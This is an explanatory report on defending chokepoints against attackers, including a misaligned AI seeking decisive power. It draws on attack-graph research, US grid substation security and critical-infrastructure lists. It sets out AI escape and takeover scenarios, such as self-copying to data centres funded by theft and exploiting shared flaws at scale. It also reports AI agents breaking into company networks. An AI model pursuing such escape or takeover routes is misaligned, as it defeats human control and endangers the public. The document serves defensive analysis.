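# Defending chokepoints and critical functions instead of every system

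## Why defenders protect some assets before others

Selective defence means protecting a few chosen assets much more strongly than the rest. Anyone with more to guard than they can guard well ends up doing some version of it. In security policy, it takes three main forms. Governments draw up national lists of the sectors, functions and companies whose failure would hurt the whole country. Organisations identify their crown jewels, the systems whose compromise would stop them from doing their essential work. A defender with a particular attacker in mind can also look for chokepoints, the assets that every route to the attacker's goal must pass through. A route is a sequence of steps that gets an attacker to its goal, along with the assets those steps require.

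Defenders developed these habits against armies, spies and criminals, but they might also work against a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The worst thing such an AI could do is gain decisive power, meaning enough control over people, weapons or resources that humans can no longer reverse the outcome. A few strong defences might prevent this, but that depends on many other factors.

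### The coverage problem

Defenders have to secure every way into a system because an attacker may need only one. *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes attackers as choosing where to search, while defenders have to cover everything they inherit.

Suppose each system an organisation runs has a 0.999 probability of holding against a given attack campaign. If failures are independent, the probability that all *n* systems hold is 0.999ⁿ. Even though each system remains equally reliable, this probability falls from about 0.99 for ten systems to about 0.37 for 1,000 and about 0.00005 (roughly one in 20,000) for 10,000.

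A defender who wants all 1,000 systems to hold with probability 0.99 has to cut each system's failure rate from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. Few organisations could make everything they own a hundred times more reliable. A defender who needs only ten of the systems to hold already reaches 0.99 at the original failure rate, which is most of the appeal of selective defence.

The Cloud Security Alliance applies the same reasoning to routes. Along any one route, the attacker has to get past every layer of defence, so three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time let through only 0.1% of attempts. But the attacker can choose among routes, and 100 routes at 0.1% each give a 9.5% chance that at least one works. In the paper's worked example, a direct assault on a company's production database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, while phishing a developer and using the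 login details stored in their browser succeeds about once in 2,200 tries. Making the database ten times harder to attack directly would therefore barely change the company's overall risk. The paper describes these figures as illustrative, not measured.

A recent case comes closer to a measurement, and it suggests that 0.999 is generous for ordinary systems. From 25 September 2026, a single hacker used AI agents to attack e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites by mid-October and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. That is a holding rate of roughly 0.92. At that rate, ten systems would all hold less than half the time, and a hundred would all hold about once in 4,200 campaigns.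 Commercial websites are easier targets than a weapons laboratory, for example, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But it does show that choosing ten assets to protect achieves little unless the defender also makes them far stronger than the average system.

### Two assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculation for 1,000 systems assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often aren't. *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, September 2026) describes AI agents that compromised 395 organisations through flaws in one shared product, the print-management software PaperCut. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI and critical infrastructure, warns of a similar exposure where many operators rely on the same AI model or supplier.

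If 1,000 systems each fail one time in a thousand, the probability that all of them hold is 0.37 if they fail independently and 0.999 if they always fail together. But in the second case, the defender loses every system at once one time in a thousand. In practice, a breach of one system also makes others more likely to fail, because a stolen password can open several systems.

The figure for ten assets is more reliable. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.01, so all ten will hold at least 99% of the time, regardless of how their failures are connected. But those connections can make the 0.001 estimate wrong.

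The other assumption is that one breach is enough. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepted that in most organisations an intruder with a foothold soon controls the rest, but pointed out that intruders must hide every trace of their presence, while the defender needs to notice only one to start responding. Someone is therefore more likely to spot an intrusion the further it spreads. An intruder who needs twenty steps, with a 95% chance of escaping notice at each, gets through all twenty unseen only about 36% of the time.

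An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it before the intruder has finished. Its value also depends on what the intruder wanted. SharkNinja, one of the companies breached in the autumn campaign, said the agents had reached a standalone site that carried only product support information. That breach was not enough for an attacker after the company's finances, but it might have been enough for one looking for any machine to run on.

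### What AI changes

Until recently, attackers had too few skilled people to cover every target. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that this shortage confined tailored attacks to high-value targets and left everyone else facing generic, automated ones. AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so attacks can be worthwhile even if most of them fail. The hacker in the autumn campaign wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and spent about $5,000 on AI use, or about $50 for each successful break-in. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's public application, they searched for related infrastructure, found an exposed control panel and worked on it for hours until they broke in.

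Selective defence leaves less critical systems with only ordinary protection. Many of these systems have stayed safe partly because no competent attacker had time to target them, but a misaligned AI that can run many copies of itself would have the time.

Defenders have AI too, and not all the evidence favours attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines under the same conditions. When a defence counted only if it also kept the service running, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. But the coverage problem remains even if the two sides are equally matched on each machine, because a defender with 1,000 machines has almost no chance if losing any one of them is fatal.

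Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 work on how the balance shifts as both sides spend more, summarised in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), offers some support for selective defence. At low levels of investment, extra spending tends to favour the attacker, who can use any flaw the defender has missed. But a defender who invests enough can plausibly find every flaw in the system. Few defenders can spend that much on everything, but they might on a handful of assets. Mozilla's experience fits this pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and that Mozilla fixed them all in one release. Participants in the wider programme that included Mozilla's work had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws found in the initial evaluation period.

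### Limiting damage and preventing a takeover

Selective defence can serve two aims that are easy to confuse: limiting the damage when something fails or comes under attack, and stopping an attacker from gaining decisive power.

Governments' lists of critical assets cover those whose loss would do grave harm, whether or not any attacker needs them. In the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, a law from 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy or public health. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, applies nearly the same test to functions in *National Critical Functions*. The 2001 law also sets out the national policy that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable". That standard is sensible for blackouts, but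 it rests on the assumption that some disruptions will happen and that people will recover from them, and by definition nobody recovers from a takeover.

Preventing national damage and keeping an AI from gaining power can require protecting different assets. A water treatment plant belongs on any list of critical assets, yet controlling it might bring an AI no closer to power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which an escaped AI copies itself to scattered data centres and supports itself with stolen funds. Losing control of one modest commercial data centre would do little national damage, but it could be the decisive step in such an AI's rise to power. The two aims still overlap, since an AI might cripple a country's infrastructure to stop people from resisting.

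Limiting damage and denying an attacker decisive power also call for different work. Damage comes in degrees, so a programme that prevents nine-tenths of it has done very well. But a defence that closes nine of ten routes to decisive power may achieve nothing, because the attacker can take the tenth. Redundancy can help with the first aim and hurt the second. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a shift in US policy towards resilience, which includes building in spare capacity so that no single component is so critical. A spare data centre reduces the harm from losing the first, but it also gives an attacker who needs only one data centre a second chance to get it.

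### The argument in four premises

Applied to a takeover, the argument for selective defence has four premises:

1. **Necessity.** Every route to decisive power needs at least one of a small set of assets.
2. **Identification.** Defenders can name those assets before the attack.
3. **Separation.** Those assets can stay safe when the systems around them fall.
4. **Holding.** Defenders can hold those assets against an attacker as able as the AI in question.

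If all four are true, ordinary protection is enough for everything else, at least for preventing a takeover. Ordinary systems would still fail, perhaps often and with serious harm, but no combination of those failures would give an attacker decisive power.

The argument depends on all four of its premises. Someone who is 80% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident in the conclusion.

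The argument depends most on necessity, the claim that there is a small blocking set, meaning a group of assets that includes at least one from every route. Hendrycks and his co-authors give a reason to doubt this claim. They describe companies and armed forces handing authority to AI systems through decisions that each look sensible, until humans have no effective control left, without anyone breaking into a system. Even if necessity is true, identification can fail, because knowing which assets are decisive is of little use to defenders who learn it only afterwards.

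The Cloud Security Alliance says that giving the crown jewels the strongest controls is necessary but not sufficient, because neglected systems often connect to protected ones. Its examples include an administrator's old workstation that leads to the main production console, and a forgotten storage folder that leads to the system that checks everyone's identity. An attacker who takes over these neglected systems first may be able to avoid the strongest controls.

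The opening arithmetic overstates the defender's chances of keeping assets safe over time. The figure of 0.99 for ten assets covers a single campaign, but *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) points out that defenders have to succeed continuously as well as across assets. Ten assets that each face 100 independent campaigns must withstand 1,000 attacks, and the chance that they withstand them all is 0.37, the same as for 1,000 systems facing one campaign. Reducing the number of assets gives the defender more time. To keep the assets safe for long, defenders must also push each one's failure rate well below one in a thousand per campaign, against an attacker that may be improving.

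## What makes an asset a chokepoint rather than merely critical

An asset is critical if its loss would do serious harm, and it is a chokepoint if an attacker cannot succeed without it. Many assets are one but not the other.

A large hospital is critical because patients die if it closes. But an attacker who wants to steal a weapons design does not need the hospital, so even perfect security there would not slow the theft.

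Conversely, suppose a manufacturer's industrial control units accept new software only from one obscure update server. If the server were destroyed, customers would wait a week or two for their next update, and hardly anyone else would notice. But an attacker who wants to run malicious code on all those units has to control the server first, provided that the units really do refuse software from anywhere else. The server is a chokepoint for that goal, even though it is barely critical. A definition of critical infrastructure based on "incapacity or destruction", like the one in the 2001 US law, would probably leave it out, because the danger comes from an attacker using the server while it works normally.

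Whether an asset is a chokepoint depends on the attacker's goal and capabilities. The hospital becomes one for an attacker who wants medical records that exist nowhere else. The update server stops being one for an attacker who finds a flaw that lets them install software directly on the control units. A more capable attacker has every route a weaker one has and perhaps others, so a very capable AI may not need an asset that every criminal gang would need.

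### Blocking sets

Many goals have no single chokepoint, and the defender then needs a blocking set of several assets. Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ be the attacker's routes, each written as the set of assets it requires. A set of assets H is a blocking set if it shares a member with every route:

H ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to m.

A set of assets H is a blocking set if, when the defender holds all of H, every attack route is missing something the attacker needs. A chokepoint is a blocking set with only one asset.

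Suppose an attacker has three routes to a goal: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D}. Each route requires taking both of its assets. The table shows which routes stay open under different defences. Its last column adds a fourth route, {E}, that the defender did not know about.

| Assets held | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, D} | {E} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | closed | open | open |
| B | closed | open | closed | open |
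| A and B | closed | closed | closed | open |
| A and D | closed | closed | closed | open |
| A, B and E | closed | closed | closed | closed |

No single asset closes all three known routes, but any of these pairs does: A and B, A and D, or B and C. Having several options is useful when some assets are much harder to defend than others. If B is a public website that has to accept visits from strangers, the defender can leave it exposed and defend A and D.

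The fourth route contains only E, so an attacker who takes E wins however well the defender guards A and B. Every blocking set must now include E.

Adding a route to the list can make the smallest blocking set larger but never smaller. Defenders who have missed some routes will therefore never overestimate the number of assets they have to hold, and may badly underestimate it.

Suppose each asset has a 10% chance of falling, independently of the others. The attacker then completes at least one of the three known routes about 2.8% of the time, and a perfect defence of A and B reduces this to zero. Including the overlooked route through E raises the attacker's initial chance to about 12.5%, and the same defence reduces it only to 10%, so about four-fifths of the risk remains when the defender believes it has gone.

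### Joint requirements and alternatives

When an attack route requires several assets together, the defender can block it by protecting any one of them. A thief who needs a key, an alarm code and the combination to a safe gets nothing if the owner keeps the combination secret, even if the owner is careless with the key. When there are alternative routes, the attacker can choose among them, so the defender has to block every one.

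Many real cases mix the two. Suppose the attacker needs any *k* out of *n* similar assets. The defender then has to hold *n* − *k* + 1 of them, because leaving *k* unguarded would give the attacker enough. Take a vault with three managers' keys:

- If it opens only with all three keys, the bank has to keep just one of them safe.
- If any two will open it, the bank has to keep two safe.
- If any one will do, the bank has to keep all three safe.

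A defender has to hold fewer assets when an attacker needs more of them at once. This is a reason for some optimism about defending against very ambitious attacks, which may need many things to go right together. But the advantage disappears if one thing gives access to several assets. If the same administrator's account controls both A and B, the route {A, B} effectively requires only that account.

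### Menger's theorem

A theorem Karl Menger proved in 1927 gives the minimum number of nodes a defender must hold to stop an attacker who moves through a network one node at a time. If the attacker's starting point and target have no direct link, the smallest number of intermediate nodes that blocks every path between them equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate node.

If no two of five paths share an intermediate node, holding one node can close at most one path, so the defender needs to hold at least five. Less obviously, when five is the largest number of such separate paths, some set of five nodes always blocks every path, even if the network contains millions of overlapping ones.

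Suppose an outsider could reach a company's database through the mail server, the remote-access gateway or a supplier's connection. Each leads to hundreds of staff computers, but those computers can reach the database only through one of two login servers. Because every path must use one of these servers, at most two of the hundreds of possible paths can be fully separate, and defenders can close every path by securing both servers.

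Standard algorithms quickly find the smallest set of nodes that blocks every path to the target, even in large networks. The theorem also lets testers prove that a plan is inadequate. If they find 20 separate paths to the target, no set of 19 nodes can block them all.

The equality can fail when the attacker has to combine assets instead of passing through them in sequence. The vault that opens with any two of three keys has the routes {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Any two of these share a key, so the largest number of separate routes is one, but the bank still has to keep two keys safe. In general, the number of separate routes is only a minimum for the size of the blocking set. An attacker seeking decisive power would probably have to combine several kinds of asset, so a small number of separate routes would not prove that a small blocking set exists.

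### Computing what to harden

Security researchers turn these ideas into practical advice with attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network. Specialist testers used to draw them by hand, which Oleg Sheyner and colleagues considered tedious, error-prone and impractical above about a hundred nodes. They automated the work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004).

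The method has three steps. The analyst first describes the network: its machines, the services each one runs, the connections between them, and the individual attacks available to an intruder, with each one's preconditions and effects. The analyst then states a property that should always hold, such as "the intruder never gains full control of machine 2". Finally, a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations, finds every state from which the intruder can break that property. The resulting graph contains every successful attack the model allows and leaves out states from which the intruder cannot succeed.

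The test network was small, with two machines behind a firewall. The intruder had four kinds of attack and wanted full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm. An intrusion detector monitored traffic between the outside world and the two machines, but nothing monitored traffic between the machines. An intruder who took the first machine undetected could therefore attack the second unobserved. Examining the stealthy paths also revealed where an extra detector would help most.

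The graph is only as complete as its inputs. If the model includes four kinds of attack, the program finds every way of combining them, but a fifth kind that nobody described is like route {E}.

Finding the smallest set of defences is much harder than Menger's theorem might suggest, because one measure can remove many attack steps at once. Fixing a flaw in a program, for example, removes the steps that exploit it on every machine that runs the program, so each measure closes its own irregular collection of paths. Choosing the fewest measures that together close every path is what computer scientists call the minimum hitting set problem.

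Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* describes the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of possible measures grows. Forty measures can be combined into about a trillion sets, and for 100 measures the number of sets has 31 digits.

Sheyner and Wing therefore settled for approximate answers. A common method is to repeatedly pick the measure that closes the most routes still open. This always finds a blocking set if one exists, but the set may be larger than necessary. For 1,000 routes, the method guarantees only that the set will be at most about 7.5 times the smallest possible size, although it is often much closer. A defender who can harden only ten things and gets a list of 30 may therefore not know whether a shorter list exists.

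#### Active Directory networks

Later researchers made progress by concentrating on networks that use Active Directory, the standard system for managing access to Windows computers in an organisation. In an Active Directory attack graph, the nodes are computers, user accounts and security groups, and a link from one node to another means that an attacker who controls the first can gain access to the second. The usual target is Domain Admin, the account with the highest privileges.

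Both attackers and administrators use these graphs. The tool BloodHound starts from an account that an attacker might capture by phishing and finds the shortest path to Domain Admin. That path usually takes only a few steps, even from an intern's account.

*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) studies which links a defender should block in such a graph on a limited budget. Blocking a link means withdrawing someone's access or monitoring its use, and someone may first have to check that this won't disrupt the business. If each link takes an hour and the administrator has one eight-hour day, the budget is eight links.

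Each link in the model also has a failure rate. A path of three steps that fail 10%, 20% and 50% of the time gives the attacker a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% chance of success. The attacker sees the defences and picks the entry point and path with the highest chance of success, and the defender tries to minimise that highest chance. This is more modest than closing every route, and more realistic for an administrator with a single day.

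In the model, the defender can also choose at random which path to block. Suppose two paths are equally good and share no links, and the defender has time to block only one. Blocking it achieves nothing if the attacker can see which one is blocked. But if the defender picks one at random with equal probability, and the attacker sees only the probabilities, the attacker's chance of success falls by half.

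Guo and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard in general even when every attack path is short. But they noticed that Active Directory networks tend to look like trees, because administrators organise them to match the company's departments. Most links that break the tree structure are exceptions, such as access for someone in human resources who needs a file on a marketing computer. The researchers also noticed that an attacker has only one useful way forward from most nodes, so many steps can be collapsed into one.

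These features let them handle graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, about the size of the network at an organisation with thousands of computers. They report that an older algorithm for general graphs could handle only a few hundred. Their earlier paper, *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), also produced optimal plans, but its exact method did not work on graphs with loops, which real networks contain.

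For a network of this kind, two obstacles are often more serious than limited computing power. The first is that some links cannot be cut because the organisation needs them for its normal work. The defender cannot close a path made up entirely of such links, whatever the budget. The second is the quality of the map. Organisations treat their real graphs as sensitive, so the researchers tested their methods on artificial ones. Even a real graph contains only the access that the scanning tool can detect and the exploits that are already known. An attacker who finds new flaws can add links to the graph after the defender has finished the calculation.

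### Testing the idea on the US power grid

The US power grid is a physical test of the same ideas, with the roles partly reversed. A saboteur who wants to cause a blackout is in effect looking for a blocking set, because they have to cut the paths that carry electricity to customers. The operators have to keep enough of those paths working. The saboteur's job is easier than counting paths would suggest, because when one line fails, its load moves to others and may overload them.

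In March 2014, Rebecca Smith of *The Wall Street Journal* revealed an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission. FERC had simulated the loss of important substations in the Eastern, Western and Texas regions, which have largely separate grids. It concluded that saboteurs could black out the United States from coast to coast by knocking out nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a very hot summer day. The blackout could last for weeks or possibly months, according to *A Few Attacks Could Knock Out U.S. Grid* (2014).

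Cheryl LaFleur, then FERC's acting chair, said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility", according to Courthouse News.

An attacker could bring down the grid by disabling all nine substations. If disabling only eight of them would not be enough, defending any one of the nine would block that attack, so they are not nine separate chokepoints. But Utility Dive reports that about 30 substations play an outsized role in the grid, and that FERC found different sets of nine among them whose combined loss would bring it down.

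The public findings show how few substations an attacker might need to disable, but not how many of the 30 defenders would have to protect. If any nine would do, there would be more than 14 million possible sets, and defenders would have to hold 22 substations (30 − 9 + 1) to leave the saboteurs with only eight. If every set that worked included the same substation, holding that one would be enough. The findings fit either case and everything in between.

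Whether an asset is a chokepoint also depends on the defenders' goal. A blackout of the whole country requires a collapse in all three regions, so defenders could prevent it by protecting the grid in just one. But a defence that kept the power on only in Texas would be a poor one.

#### Metcalf and the sites that need special protection

The attack that prompted much of this concern took place in April 2013, when snipers apparently fired at transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 of them. WGBH's *Small Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014) reports that officials avoided even a local blackout by sending power around the site. Metcalf was important, and damage to it was expensive, but the grid could work without it that day. The grid might have coped less well at peak demand, which FERC assumed in its study.

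Metcalf led to a mandatory physical security standard, CIP-014 (Maryland Matters, *After substation shooting, federal regulator orders review of security standards*). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes such standards for the industry, and FERC approves them. When FERC approved the first version in 2014, it described the aim as protecting "the most critical Bulk-Power System facilities". The Bulk-Power System is the high-voltage part of the grid.

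Transmission owners select the sites in two stages, starting with voltage and connections. A substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more generally goes forward for assessment. One at 200 to 499 kilovolts goes forward if it connects to at least three other substations and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Each 345-kilovolt line counts for 1,300 points and each 230-kilovolt line for 700, so three 345-kilovolt lines exceed the threshold but four 230-kilovolt lines do not.

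The owners then assess what would happen if an attack disabled each site. A substation needs special protection if its loss could make the grid unstable, split it apart uncontrollably or start a chain of failures across one of the large regional grids. The owner must study the likely threats to each of these sites and prepare a security plan.

Testing substations one at a time is a sensible place to start. If losing one substation could bring down a regional grid, that substation alone is a complete route for a saboteur, like {E} in the earlier example, so every blocking set has to include it. But this test can miss substations that are dangerous only in combination. Losing a particular set of nine could cause a national blackout even if the grid would survive the loss of any one of them.

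#### Moore County

On 3 December 2022, somebody shot at two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, hitting circuit breakers and the radiators that cool the transformers. WHQR's *Moore County attack spurs U.S. regulators to order study of electric grid security* (2022) reports that about 45,000 customers lost power and a third substation had to shut down. *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that roughly 42,000 customers lost power and five undamaged substations shut down.

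The two substations were probably not among the sites that CIP-014 protects. In written answers to Congress, Mark Aysta of Duke Energy said that each had a locked gate and a seven-foot fence topped with barbed concertina wire (Aysta, 2023, *Questions for the Record*). One also had a locked vehicle gate on its approach and a badge reader at its control building. Aysta said that measures at substations before the attack were meant to stop people from stealing equipment or getting hurt, which suggests that the two sites had no plan for resisting gunfire.

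The effects of the attack are stronger evidence. Tens of thousands of people lost power in cold weather, but the failure did not spread across the eastern grid. The standard exists to prevent that kind of spread, so leaving these substations out would have been consistent with its purpose, even though the people of Moore County were concerned about keeping their own power.

A saboteur who only wants to black out a town may need to attack just one or two substations, and there are thousands of towns to choose from. In the terms used earlier, *k* is close to one and *n* is in the tens of thousands, so defenders would have to protect nearly every substation. Protecting the 30 most important substations in the country would do almost nothing to stop such an attack. In the weeks before the Moore County attack, attackers hit six substations in Oregon and Washington, and five of those attacks disrupted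 the power supply.

Duke changed its priorities afterwards. Aysta said the company had ranked its substations mainly by their effect on the high-voltage grid and now gave more weight to the effect on customers. This makes many more substations a priority, because one that hardly matters to the regional grid may be a town's only power supply. Repairs in Moore County cost $4.55 million, and Duke planned to spend $535 million over four years on substation security across its six-state territory.

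Aysta also described a second kind of protection, faster recovery. Duke keeps spare transformers and parts, can bring in trailer-mounted transformers, and has emergency plans for its critical sites. New power transformers take a long time to arrive, and a spare helps only if it matches the unit that failed. Spares don't stop attacks, but they reduce the damage at sites that nobody had thought to guard.

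#### The present standard

Less than two weeks after the attack, FERC ordered NERC to review whether the CIP-014 standard covered enough sites, whether owners assessed them properly, and whether every high-voltage substation and main control centre should have a minimum level of protection.

NERC replied in April 2023 that the rules on which sites to assess were broad enough. It also advised against a fixed minimum level of security, partly because a uniform level might not stop a sophisticated or coordinated attack, and recommended combining physical security with spare equipment and emergency preparation. But it found that owners were carrying out the assessments inconsistently and sometimes without enough technical rigour. Selective defence depends on identifying the right sites, and this was a failure to do that reliably, since two owners might look at similar substations and reach different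 conclusions about which ones mattered.

The revised standard, CIP-014-4, addresses that problem. FERC approved it on 10 September 2026 (*Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting*, 2026). Owners will have to document their methods and run dynamic simulations, which model how the grid behaves in the moments after a substation fails. Calculations that show only where power flows settle afterwards can miss a collapse that happens before they settle.

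*Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, explains that owners will also have to consider nearby facilities when they plan for an attack. Ampyx Cyber gives the distance as 1,500 feet. If one group of attackers can hit two neighbouring substations in a single visit, testing the loss of each separately makes little sense. Assessments under the new rule would therefore find some dangerous combinations that the old ones could miss. But they would not reveal a set of nine substations spread across the country unless those sites also failed the test individually or with their neighbours.

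The new version of the standard does not broaden the rules on which substations to assess, and substations outside its scope still have no required minimum level of protection. It takes effect on 1 October 2028. Until then, owners remain subject to CIP-014-3, which was already in force when the attackers opened fire in Moore County.

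## How governments choose critical functions and companies

Grid engineers can simulate the loss of a substation to see how far the failure spreads. Governments have to make similar judgements when they list critical infrastructure such as ports, hospitals, banks and pipelines, usually without a simulation. Their record is some of the best evidence on the identification premise, the claim that defenders can identify the decisive assets before an attack.

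The evidence is indirect because officials drew up these lists to limit damage, not to prevent a takeover. But people have run water systems and pipelines for generations and know a lot about how they fail. If governments struggle to rank even these, they will probably find it harder to identify what an unfamiliar kind of attacker would need.

Attackers have also struggled to identify critical systems. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea of critical infrastructure to American and British theorists of bombing between the world wars. During the Second World War, Allied planners searched for the industrial systems whose loss would cripple the Axis war economy, but had persistent difficulty finding them. Even accurate strikes often had limited effect because the economy as a whole could absorb the damage. Planners can therefore overestimate how much an economy depends on a particular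 asset.

### The US definition and the 16 sectors

President Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure covered only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government" and gave agencies five years to eliminate any significant vulnerability in them. Even this limited set was too large and complex for that, so the agencies managed the risk instead.

The 2001 law still provides the legal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers physical and virtual systems whose loss would be "debilitating" for the country's security, economy or public health. Congress did not say how much harm counts as debilitating, so officials have to decide. The likelihood of an attack and the strength of the owner's defenses do not affect whether an asset qualifies.

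Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with one or two lead agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, leads or co-leads ten of them.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
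| Homeland Security with another agency | Government facilities; transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

AI has no sector of its own, although some have proposed designating it as critical infrastructure. An AI developer would probably fall under the information technology sector.

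Sectors are too broad for governments to use in choosing what to defend. The government facilities sector alone includes nearly 900,000 buildings and other structures, and the commercial facilities sector includes shops and hotels. Owners can use the sectors to find out which officials to call, but the sectors don't establish which owners those officials should help first.

Companies that belong to a sector mostly receive offers of help. CISA provides free vulnerability scans, physical security surveys and advice, and each sector has had councils where companies and officials could exchange information. In March 2025, DHS ended the legal framework that had kept many of those discussions confidential since 2006. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that the department proposed a replacement in July 2026, after a backlash from experts and infrastructure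 operators.

Legal duties vary widely by industry. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations issued by 37 agencies. They covered private companies in nine of the 16 sectors. About 70% require companies to report incidents, plans, audits or other information to the government. A company in a critical sector can therefore have few federal security duties, while a bank may have to report the same incident to several regulators.

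### Listing assets

After the attacks of September 2001, officials tried to list the individual assets that needed protection. DHS's National Asset Database had 160 entries in 2003. The department then asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database had 77,069 entries.

The department's inspector general examined the database that year and found many "unusual, or out-of-place, assets" whose importance was not apparent, and no assurance that the database included the assets that were critical. It listed nuclear power plants and dams, but also petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

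The nominators had not agreed on what counted as one asset. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as a single item, while New York City listed its subway stations separately. Any count of critical assets depends on such choices, so the work needed to protect "the top 100" varies greatly depending on whether an item is a station or a railway.

In 2007, Congress required DHS to keep a separate, classified list of the assets whose loss would cause national or regional catastrophe. The National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which CISA now runs, produces it in roughly three steps:

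1. A state or other partner nominates an asset, describes a scenario such as a terrorist attack or natural disaster, and estimates the consequences.
2. CISA compares the estimates with thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security.
3. CISA rejects the nomination or places the asset in Level 1 or Level 2. A Level 1 asset has to pass the thresholds in at least two of the four categories, and its loss could do harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 2001 attacks.

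The programme also accepts groups of facilities that a single event could disrupt, even if none of them would qualify alone. DHS saw the need for this in 2008, when hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged several refineries and caused a national shortage of certain petrochemicals. Grouping lets the programme list some dangerous combinations that testing substations one at a time would miss, but only if someone nominates them.

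### What the auditors found in 2022

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) gives the fullest public account of how officials made and used this list. The auditors focused on four sectors and interviewed officials in six of CISA's ten regions and in several states. The interviews are not nationally representative, but the programme's own data are consistent with what the officials said.

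In May 2021, the list contained 1,404 assets, 88 of them in Level 1. It had grown by only 38 since the 2018 fiscal year, although states had nominated 421 assets over that period. CISA had rejected most of the nominations, often because they lacked evidence about economic losses or evacuation times. The programme had stopped the uncontrolled growth of the old database, but a senior CISA official told the auditors that it was no longer finding significant infrastructure that officials did not already know about.

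Few states took part. Of the 56 states and territories, 10 sent nominations or updates in 2017, 6 in 2018, 11 in 2019 and 14 in 2021. Only one did in 2020, when DHS did not ask for updates. Some states had said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

The estimates were also hard to check. One of CISA's regional security advisers had two weeks to validate dozens of entries and described their consequence estimates as "a total guess". CISA's headquarters replied that it had asked regional staff only to confirm that the facilities were still operating under similar conditions. That leaves it unclear who, if anyone, was able to check the estimates.

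Few officials used the list. Three of the 12 regional advisers used it to a limited degree when they planned visits, and one of the six state agencies used it regularly. None of the lead agencies for the four sectors did. Nine of the 12 advisers, and all ten infrastructure stakeholders GAO spoke to, questioned whether the programme was relevant or useful.

Two of the complaints are especially relevant to whether governments can identify what is critical. The first came from the water sector. Before a major hurricane in 2017, officials found that the list could include a large hospital but leave out the water system it needed to stay open. If the water failed, the hospital would have to evacuate even if its buildings survived.

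The other complaint concerned cyberattacks, which 20 of the 25 stakeholders ranked among their most prevalent threats. CISA officials gave the example of a large transformer with an exploitable flaw. Losing one transformer might do little harm, so it would not pass the thresholds. But an attacker who used the same flaw against many transformers at once could cause a regional or national emergency. The nomination process did not capture this kind of danger, and an AI running many copies of itself would be well suited to such an attack.

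#### The changes since 2022

DHS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed five. CISA contacted the states that had not taken part and changed its procedures to encourage responses. By March 2024, it had also reviewed the thresholds and judged them appropriate to current threats. Its guidance for fiscal year 2025 lets states nominate assets based on cyber-driven events.

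These changes should make the list more current. GAO closed the recommendations because CISA had improved its process, but nobody has shown publicly that the resulting list is more accurate. Because the thresholds stayed the same, the transformers might still be left off the list unless someone nominated them as a group.

### Listing companies

The government has also listed companies. An attacker who breaks into a company's network may reach dozens of its sites, and a company, unlike a building, can change its defences.

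In February 2013, President Obama's Executive Order 13636 told the homeland security secretary to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects. Officials call the owners Section 9 entities, after the part of the order that created the list. GAO describes the list but doesn't say how many entities are on it.

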